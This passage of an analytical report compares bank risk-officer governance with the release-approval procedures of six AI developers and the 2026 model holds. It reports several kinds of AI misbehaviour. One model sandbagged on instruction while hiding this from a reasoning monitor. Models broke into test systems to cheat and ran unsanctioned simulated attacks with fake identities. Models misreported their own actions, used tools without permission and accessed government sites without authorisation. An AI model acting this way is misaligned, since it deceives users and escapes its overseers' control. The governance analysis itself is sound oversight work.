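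The results on reporting lines are consistent with this, because an officer with direct access to the board is more like the one at the third bank. Aebi and colleagues recommend that the chief executive and the risk officer hold equal rank, ideally with both reporting to the board, and they accept that this may reduce the bank's profit somewhat in normal years. The American rule is a compromise that requires the risk officer to report to both the board and the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues did not test that arrangement, because they compared officers who reported to the board with officers who reported to the chief executive.

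The evidence conflicts on whether large shareholders limit risk-taking. In the 2015 UC Irvine talk *Be Careful What You Regulate*, Dobbin argued that chief executives with large shareholdings and big institutional investors curbed the officers' appetite for risky derivatives. But Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more large shareholders did worse in the crisis. Perhaps such investors disliked exotic derivatives but accepted other risks, such as ordinary loans to weak borrowers. Either way, a company should not count on its owners to restrain it.

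### Did the officers cause any of this?

A bank that expects trouble, or is about to expand a risky business, has more reason to hire a risk officer. Its risk may then rise after the appointment even if the officer did nothing to raise it. Pernell's result is open to this objection. Many banks appointed risk officers in the early 2000s, just as the credit derivatives market was starting to grow quickly, and a bank planning to enter that market would have wanted an expert in it.

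Studies of strong officers could make the opposite error. Cautious directors are more likely to give a risk officer high pay and a direct line to the board, but they are also more likely to turn down dangerous business themselves, so the officer can get credit for the directors' caution. The harm from weak officers and the benefit from strong ones could therefore both be smaller than they look.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by using changes at similar banks to predict changes in each bank's index. If a bank strengthens its risk function because its peers are doing so, the change is less likely to reflect that bank's private worries. The method helps, but whole groups of banks can see the same trouble coming. Aebi and colleagues used data from 2006 to explain returns in 2007 and 2008, so the crisis cannot have caused the reporting lines. They acknowledge that they had no valid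 way to rule out other hidden differences between the banks.

A law that requires banks to have a chief risk officer allows a better test, because it applies even to banks that had chosen not to have one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues used the Dodd-Frank rules to compare the change in risk at banks that had to create the post with the change at banks that already had it. They measured risk by how much each bank's share price moved from day to day.

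Of the 23 banks that were above the $50 billion threshold throughout, only four did not already have a chief risk officer in 2010. Risk fell in both groups after the crisis, but it fell less at those four, and the gap was equal to 23% of the typical bank's risk. The gap more likely arose because the other 19 had been hit harder in the crisis, and so had further to recover, than because the rule made the four riskier. The difference was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out.

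*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises the final version of the research, which used data up to 2018 and tested risk committees as well as officers. Of 120 versions of the analysis, 83% showed no significant effect, 14% showed significantly higher risk and 3%, about what chance would produce, showed significantly lower risk.

I think this is good evidence that the rule had no large, reliable benefit, but weak evidence about smaller benefits, because four banks are too few to reveal a modest improvement. The paper suggests that some banks may have appointed an officer without giving that person any power, or that closer attention to risk led some banks to take less of it and others to take more. Having a chief risk officer and a risk committee does not guarantee that a bank will avoid large losses. JPMorgan Chase had both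 in 2012, when a flawed trading strategy in London cost it $6 billion, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out.

### HBOS, Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

Averages hide what an officer's day is like. Official inquiries into three failed banks give a better idea of where the power ran out.

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that needed a rescue in 2008. His job was to make sure the bank followed its regulator's rules. He could investigate any division and report his findings to the directors, but he could not change a sales target or stop a loan. In 2004 he warned the directors that the sales culture had outgrown the controls. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him around the end of that year, in what the bank called a reorganisation. The new head of risk came from the sales side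 and, by Moore's account to a parliamentary committee in 2009, had never worked in risk management. HBOS replied that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated Moore's allegations and found no merit in them.

In its 2013 report on the collapse of HBOS, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the bank's central risk function had been weak by design, with too little expertise and standing to challenge the heads of its divisions. Moore had warned mainly about sales to ordinary customers, but the largest losses came from lending to companies. Keeping him might not have saved HBOS, though a bank willing to keep him might also have looked harder at its corporate loans. Britain has since made senior bank managers personally accountable for the areas they run.

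Madelyn Antoncic was chief risk officer at Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, and her department was well regarded. She could measure the bank's risks, propose limits and argue against deals, but she could not enforce the limits. She opposed the bank's growing holdings of investments that would be hard to sell in an emergency. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in 2010 that Lehman's executives had exceeded some limits and raised others, including the one for the whole company, and had left some of the riskiest investments out of the bank's stress tests. In 2007 they moved Antoncic to a job in government relations and replaced her with the former chief financial officer.

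Valukas did not think creditors had a good legal claim against the executives for any of this. The bank had set the limits itself, and its managers were entitled to use their business judgement about them. An internal limit that management can lift restrains management only for as long as it wants to keep the limit.

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of its last year, although it was large enough for the Federal Reserve's rule to apply. The previous officer gave up the role in April 2022, and the successor had been there for only a few weeks when the bank failed in March 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. By the time the successor arrived, the bank's long-term bonds had already lost much of their value because interest rates had risen, and selling them would only have realized the losses.

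The vacancy explains less than it seems to, because the bank had bought most of those bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a risk officer. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, found that the bank had breached its limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. A strong officer might have refused the new assumptions. Lam told Banking Dive that the bank had lacked a strong, independent chief risk officer. If so, the trouble began well before the vacancy.

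### What carries over to AI companies

The human behavior seen at banks carries over easily to AI companies. A product team has less reason to test a model thoroughly if it knows the safety team will test it later. A risk officer who wants to be useful to the business can come to see the job as getting models launched, and can treat a wide safety margin as something to use up. AI companies can also change an inconvenient test or move an inconvenient person, as banks did.

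Other parts of banks' experience apply poorly to AI companies. A bank loses small amounts of money all the time, so its risk officer can check predicted losses against actual ones. If the bank's model predicts a loss of more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, that should happen two or three times a year. If it happens 15 times, the model is clearly wrong. A frontier developer gets some feedback of this kind on lesser harms, such as attempts to use an AI model for fraud, but none on whether the model would help someone start an epidemic.

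Banks also set their limits in money. If a desk with a $30 million limit has $40 million at risk, the chief executive can allow it but can't easily deny that the desk is over its limit. An AI company's limit might be that a model must not give a novice "real help" with making a pathogen. The risk officer might say that a model does, and the head of research might reply that the same facts are in any university library and that the testers were not really novices. Both may be sincere. The company can then launch the model without anyone having overruled the risk officer, because on paper they disagreed only about whether the model had reached the limit. Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank got around their limits even though these were set in money, but investigators could use the figures afterwards to trace what had happened.

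AI companies also differ from banks in who bears the losses. A bank's shareholders bear much of the loss from its mistakes, which gives the directors a selfish reason to listen to the risk officer. Most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no connection with the developer, so the officer has to persuade directors to give up revenue mainly to protect outsiders.

Large banks also have government examiners who work on site or visit constantly, read internal risk reports and can talk to the risk officer without the chief executive in the room. Silicon Valley Bank still failed with 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. But a risk officer can take concerns to examiners before the damage is done, and a chief executive who knows that an examiner will read the officer's report has a reason to answer it. AI companies have no resident examiners.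 The AI Office mostly acts after a release, and the companies will choose and pay the auditors promised under the Accord.

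## From test results to launch: who recommends, who decides and who can stop it

Regulators mostly learn of a release decision after a company has made it, so anyone who stops a dangerous model before launch will probably work for the developer or sit on its board. The six companies have published broadly similar procedures, in which staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, experts judge the results and the safeguards, and senior people decide. They differ in whether anyone can overrule those senior people and, if so, whether that person would hear of an objection in time. OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more detail than the other four.

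### OpenAI's route from test to launch

OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets the company's own rules for severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the document the company uses to comply with California's SB 53, and it also serves as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. For details of release decisions, it refers readers to an appendix of the older document. Together they produce this sequence:

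1. Staff run quick tests that stand in for the real danger, such as a set of questions about virology. A low score can help rule the danger out. A high score does not prove that the danger exists, so staff follow it up with slower tests, including attempts by human experts to get harmful help from the model.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges whether the model has reached a "High" or a "Critical" threshold. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open new routes.
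3. If the model has reached a threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend a launch, more safeguards or more testing.
4. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can step in.

The second step matters because if the group finds that a model is below the High threshold, the model can be released without the safeguards that a High model needs, and nobody has to overrule anyone. As a precaution, OpenAI has made a habit of treating a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule that out.

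The group's members are leaders from different parts of the company, so they all ultimately work for the chief executive, who can reject their advice. OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion, "as informed by recommendations" from the group and, where appropriate, outside experts. A chief executive who launched a model against the group's advice would have to write this justification without its support, but neither framework expressly requires the justification to mention the disagreement.

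OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. This is firmer than SB 53 requires, and California can enforce it. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable through what it calls a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a chief executive who disagrees with the safety staff can judge the evidence differently and deploy the model without breaking the promise.

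Neither document lets the head of safety systems or the head of preparedness refuse a launch. Under the 2026 framework, both may propose changes to the framework, as may the general counsel and several others. Saachi Jain, who now leads the safety organisation, may well have a strong voice in the Safety Advisory Group, but on paper the group only makes recommendations.

### A procedure that OpenAI is rewriting

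OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which notes that most of the text dates from 2023. Two weeks later, the company used the existing framework to rate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. The company does not appear to have published a replacement framework by early December.

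OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it deploys a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a launch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, on a frontier model. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn this into a procedure.

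This supports part of OpenAI's argument for placing safety staff within research. It also makes an unclear reporting line a bigger problem. A training run has no launch date or press release to prompt directors to ask questions, so they depend even more on someone telling them that the safety staff want to stop it.

### The committee above the chief executive

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee oversees major releases and can "delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Sam Altman, the chief executive, was an original member but left later in 2024, which made the committee more independent of the person whose decisions it reviews.

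The committee gained some outside protection in October 2025. OpenAI was changing its corporate structure so that it could raise money more easily, and it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to oppose the change. Both officials supervise charities, and a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. They let the restructuring go ahead in return for formal commitments, of which these matter most for a release decision:

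- Safety and security come before financial considerations when the company decides about them.
- The committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the launch.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

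Because the committee can act below the thresholds, it doesn't have to settle whether a model has reached one. It can hold a launch even if it accepts that the model is below the High threshold.

In an Associated Press interview carried by SecurityWeek (*Who is Zico Kolter?*), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements probably matter mainly because they make those powers last. A board can reorganise its own committees whenever it likes, but OpenAI would now have to explain such a change to two attorneys general.

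Sources differ on how much power the committee has. Under the agreements it can halt a release, while Kolter, in the same interview, spoke of an ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He may simply have been polite, since a chief executive would find it hard to refuse a request from a committee that can also give an order. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, goes further and writes that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a model.

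OpenAI's published frameworks give the chief executive the decision and the committee a power to intervene. They do not say that the committee must approve every major launch. The difference would matter when time is short. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group advises on Tuesday that a model should wait, the chief executive rejects the advice on Wednesday, and the launch is planned for Thursday. A late report to the committee would delay the launch if the committee had to approve it, but would help the launch go ahead if the committee had to intervene to stop it.

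The committee therefore depends on hearing about disagreements quickly. When OpenAI introduced its framework in 2023, it promised to send the Safety Advisory Group's reports to the company's leaders and the board at the same time. The 2025 version lets the committee see the process and ask for reports, which is less useful if directors do not know there is something to ask about. Kolter's right to attend company board meetings helps only if the board meets before the launch.

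### Who sits on the committee, and what it has done

When Kolter gave his interview in late 2025, the committee had four members: Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so the committee has five members if none of the others has left.

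Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, while at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model might turn against the people who built it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, and that developers should slow down where necessary.

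A chief executive who wanted to avoid challenges would not pick someone like Christiano. He can question test results on their technical merits, a job that previously fell mostly to Kolter. But OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules, and under an ordinary majority rule he would need the support of two of the other four members to stop a launch.

Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Executives may accept a delay more readily if it is private, but confidentiality also means that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee has ever used its power. Christiano's statement contains a stricter standard, that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

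The committee's staff may matter as much as its members. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff, but that the commitments could turn out to be "just the words on paper". Without its own staff, the committee's five part-time directors have to rely on reports from the organisation they oversee.

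OpenAI employees see the committee as one of several places to take a concern. After OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. Neither framework states a role for the council in its release procedure.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

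At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, decide together based on a Risk Report, which covers all the models on the market and some that only staff use. After experts draft the report, the company collects comments from other staff, who look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually from trusted outsiders. The draft then goes to Amodei and Kaplan with the comments attached. After approving the report and any plans that depend on it, they promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

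The attached comments are the most useful feature for a dissenter. A researcher who thinks a test was too easy can write that during the review, and the objection should reach the directors without the researcher having to bypass anyone. OpenAI's frameworks contain no equivalent promise. The weakness of the comments is that the directors normally receive them after the decision.

The board may not receive this package before a particular launch. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and does not tie it to individual releases. When it launches a model that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The policy lists approval of "relevant" deployment decisions among the officer's duties, so Kaplan should be involved. But it does not expressly require the staff review or the package for the board for this separate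 analysis. Anthropic may follow the same steps anyway. If it doesn't, a dissenting comment might not reach the board until the next full report.

The people who must agree depend on the matter in hand:

| Matter | Chief executive and officer | Board | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Risk Report and the release plans that depend on it | Decide | Learns afterwards | Learns afterwards |
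| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Approve | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Propose | Approves | Gives its views first |
| Choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | No specific role | Gives its views first | Must approve |
| Reports that staff have broken the policy | The officer is one possible recipient | Gets quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | No specific role |

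If a competitor already sells a model that gives real help with cyberattacks, Anthropic might accept that its own new model is dangerous but argue that it adds little to the existing danger. Companies under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive, which is a good reason to require a second opinion. The policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison with rivals plays a "major role" in a decision. Presumably Amodei and Kaplan judge that first, although the board and the trust can read the report and object.

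OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge doing so, and the embarrassment of that is the main check on its use of the exception, whereas Anthropic's rule involves people who can refuse.

### An objection and a broken rule take different paths

Anthropic also lets staff report violations of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can take a complaint to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The board hears about all such reports every quarter, including those the company could not confirm.

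This path is faster and better protected than the review comments, but it covers only breaches of the policy, such as skipping a required test. If the company runs the test and an employee thinks it should delay the model because of the result, there is no breach to report. The employee has to rely on the comments or on persuading Kaplan.

Persuading him may be harder than it was under earlier versions of the policy, which committed Anthropic to safeguards that would bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level regardless of what rivals did. Since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the company instead explains in each report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That argument is serious, but the change leaves an objector with no fixed limit to point to, and an objection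 becomes one consideration to weigh against the benefits of launching.

The policy commits Anthropic more firmly in one situation. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival is close behind, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

The company can be more cautious than the procedure requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. A chief executive who wants to wait needs little help from a procedure, so the officer's authority matters when the chief executive wants to launch.

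Outside reviewers come in too late to settle such a dispute. When Anthropic uses them, it sends them the Risk Report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The company hopes eventually for reviewers to finish before the directors consider the report. About once a year, it also commissions a check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check could reveal that Kaplan never approved a launch, but it could not show whether an approval he gave was a mistake.

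### Who could overrule Anthropic's chief executive

The board can overrule Amodei, as most boards can overrule a chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors and can remove those it elects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The newest trustee Anthropic has announced is Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis.

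Replacing directors is an awkward way to stop a launch planned for next week, because the trust would have to find new ones and wait for them to act. It would more likely call the board and rely on the unspoken threat of replacing its members. Its more practical powers are to withhold approval when a Risk Report relies on comparison with rivals and to demand an outside review of any report.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the documents for the company's stock-market listing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks good for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Kaplan, as a founder, therefore belongs to a group that could, with the employees' help, overrule the body meant to oversee him and the chief executive. That makes the trust a weaker check on the two of them when they agree.

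Kaplan's authority is best described as a veto that can be overridden, though this is uncertain because the policy does not specify what happens if he refuses approval. The policy also does not protect him from being replaced as officer. A hired successor without a founder's votes would have much less authority under the same policy.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four companies' procedures are shorter. The details below come from frameworks that they published in 2025 and may since have revised.

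Google DeepMind's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the September 2025 version of the framework, the company makes the model generally available only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate. An earlier version named three bodies that might review such a model: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google.

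The launch therefore has to wait for approval, which is a good rule. But the framework does not specify which council decides, whether one member can block approval, or whether Google's chief executive can overrule the decision. Shane Legg, who leads the AGI Safety Council, might have a veto or just one vote among many.

Microsoft's staff send their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. In the recommendation, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives make the final decision. Microsoft's framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight, but it does not give the board a specific power over a release or require anyone to tell the board when the executives reject a recommendation.

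The framework does not name the executives who make the decision, so Natasha Crampton's title of chief responsible AI officer does not establish how much power she has over it. She helps make the decision if she is one of those executives or acts as a delegate, but can only advise if her role is limited to signing the recommendation.

At Meta, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with specialists from elsewhere in the company where needed. The unnamed leadership group then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. The framework forbids releasing a model whose risk remains high and requires the company to stop developing one whose risk is critical and cannot be reduced. These rules are strong, but the leadership group applies them itself. If the head of safety belongs to the group and loses the argument, the framework provides no way to appeal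 to the board.

xAI's framework contains something that the others mostly lack, a limit expressed as a number. In its August 2025 version, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in the company's tests before deployment. An outsider with the results could check that limit as easily as a bank examiner can check a trading desk's losses, though a model might pass the test and still be dangerous in other ways. The framework has its "risk owners" but does not name the person who confirms that a model has passed, or the person who could allow a launch if it hadn't.

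### The six procedures compared

OpenAI has the strongest formal check on management, because a committee of directors can halt a launch and the chief executive cannot restart it. The company's head of safety can only advise. Anthropic's risk officer has more power than that, and the board is usually informed later. None of the six companies clearly gives a final veto to the person who does a risk officer's daily work.

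In the table, an override includes a decision by the company's leaders to reject their own safety experts' recommendation. "Not stated" means the published framework does not cover the point, though the company may have internal rules that do.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule the decider | Must the company record or publish an override? | Safety officer's degree of authority |
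| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee | Written justification for each release; no express duty to record or publish the disagreement | Head of safety: to advise |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with staff comments | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board; the trust indirectly, by replacing directors | Staff comments on Risk Reports go to the board and the trust; no duty to publish a disagreement | Responsible Scaling Officer: probably to veto subject to override |
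| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | "The appropriate governance function", probably a council | Not stated | Not stated | No single officer; the council leaders' individual powers are not public |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | The board in principle; no specific procedure | Not stated | Chief responsible AI officer: at least to advise, more if she is one of the deciders |
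| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other specialists | An unnamed leadership group | Not stated | Not stated | No public officer to place |
| xAI (2025) | Not stated; "risk owners" handle particular risks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No public officer to place |

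## Releases that were held back, and who held them back

The published procedures mostly leave release decisions to management, and in 2026 management seems to have made them. OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have held back a model or its training at least six times that year. No public account shows a board committee or an independent officer forcing any of these decisions.

| When (2026) | What the company held back | Who announced it | What followed |
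| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic: general access to Claude Mythos Preview | The company | Access for selected organisations |
| Summer | OpenAI: some frontier training | The company | Its largest paused run restarted on August 28 |
| August | OpenAI: parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, and its release | The company | Release on September 3, with limits on cybersecurity work |
| Late September | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | The company | A promise to resume once it had more safeguards |
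| September 28 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |
| November 30 | Anthropic: general release of new advanced models | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Too recent to tell |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore gave it to selected organisations, many of which build or defend widely used programs, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

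Amodei and Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, presumably decided on this restriction together, but outsiders do not know whether either had to persuade the other. The company gave up sales to ordinary customers but kept some business and earned some goodwill, so a risk officer can probably win a restriction like this more easily than an outright refusal to release.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the market

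OpenAI said on August 7 that it "cannot rule out" that its next model had Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The model received a firm rating on September 1, two days before its launch.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. To test this, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy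 of the browser lacked some of the real product's defences, so they gave Astra the official version, which it broke through in another 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, got a more modest result. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test suites, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the stricter one even though that brought extra duties. This suggests that the people rating Astra were not just trying to get it launched.

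The safeguards had to deal with criminals who might use Astra and with the possibility that Astra would attack something on its own. To guard against criminals, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. In tests with prompts designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in 12 of these prompts still got past the refusal training. OpenAI backed up this training with other filters and at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

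OpenAI relied on better training to guard against unprompted attacks, and on monitoring software that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which models faced very hard tasks and could cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

The monitoring was the weaker of these two defences. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these cases with Astra, but nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this unprompted, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This matters because the Safety Advisory Group relies on test scores to judge how dangerous a model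 is.

OpenAI published all this and released the model. An internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then "OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient". This followed the company's framework, under which staff advise and management decides. OpenAI's description of the decision does not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee.

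Management also had no fixed standard to apply. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the framework left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, which OpenAI had not made. The company was therefore working out which safeguards a Critical model needed while it decided whether Astra had them.

The decision looked more questionable after the launch. On September 28 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Among other things, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, the finding contrasts with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date. On September 9 OpenAI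 had already added a warning to its own results that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the precautions had delayed the launch by "a certain number of weeks". The company also says that monitoring every customer task in which Astra uses tools takes significant computing power.

### Two pauses in training

Part of that delay came from a pause in training after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it better isolated its training systems and expanded its monitoring. It then resumed smaller work but held back larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter security requirements. It restarted the largest of these on August 28.

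OpenAI's slowdown of Astra may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos for similar reasons in April, but that model was already finished.

About four weeks after the restart, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Either the August requirements had proved inadequate or the company had learned something new about older incidents. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). That condition depends on OpenAI's own confidence,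 so outsiders cannot check whether the company has met it.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, OpenAI cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The new model was better at finishing long tasks without help. Zeff (2026) broke the story in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reporting that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

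Jain told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The two faults are worse together, since an agent asked to tidy a customer database might delete records without permission and then mislead the user about who deleted them.

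In a statement that day, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI does not appear to have published the test scores or defined the bar. The company's framework rates three dangers (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself), and deception is not one of them. But OpenAI counts good behaviour among the safeguards for a model with Critical cyber skills, so a less obedient version of Astra might also have failed the framework's test. The researchers' concerns may have counted because of the framework or because management happened to share them.

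OpenAI gave up a product it could have announced the next day at DevDay, its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But the lasting damage was probably modest, because GPT-6 Astra was still on sale and the company kept the underlying model to build later versions on. OpenAI later released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation.

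Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks. OpenAI thought some testers had missed last-minute improvements. An internal auditor would want to know how late those changes came and whether the safety staff tested the model before or after them.

### Did the Safety and Security Committee take part?

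There is no public evidence that the committee took part in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Press accounts quote Jain and credit the researchers who raised the concerns, and OpenAI does not appear to have said who made the final decision. The chief executive or someone close to him would normally have to approve a cancellation of this size, but that is an inference.

The committee has used its power on other occasions. Kolter, its chair, said more about them when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman than he had to the Associated Press. According to Not For Private Gain, he told the court that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times it had delayed a model by asking for more information before its "final review", and that nobody had pushed back.

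His mention of a final review suggests that the committee routinely reviews important models before release, which OpenAI's published frameworks do not clearly promise. If so, management may have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached the committee, possibly because executives expected directors to object. A committee can influence a decision this way without meeting, but outsiders could not distinguish this from a decision management would have made anyway.

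### Anthropic's pause

Amodei announced Anthropic's pause himself, in an essay on November 30. Eadicicco reports that the stated reason was to make sure safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. That reason concerns Anthropic's models in general, whereas OpenAI had cancelled one model over particular test results.

A company that pauses a model's general release can still train it, let staff use it or offer it to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. OpenAI's training pauses went further, which matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

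Kaplan's part in the decision is not publicly known. The announcement doesn't show whether he, as Responsible Scaling Officer, proposed it, agreed to it or merely heard about it.

### What a cancelled launch proves

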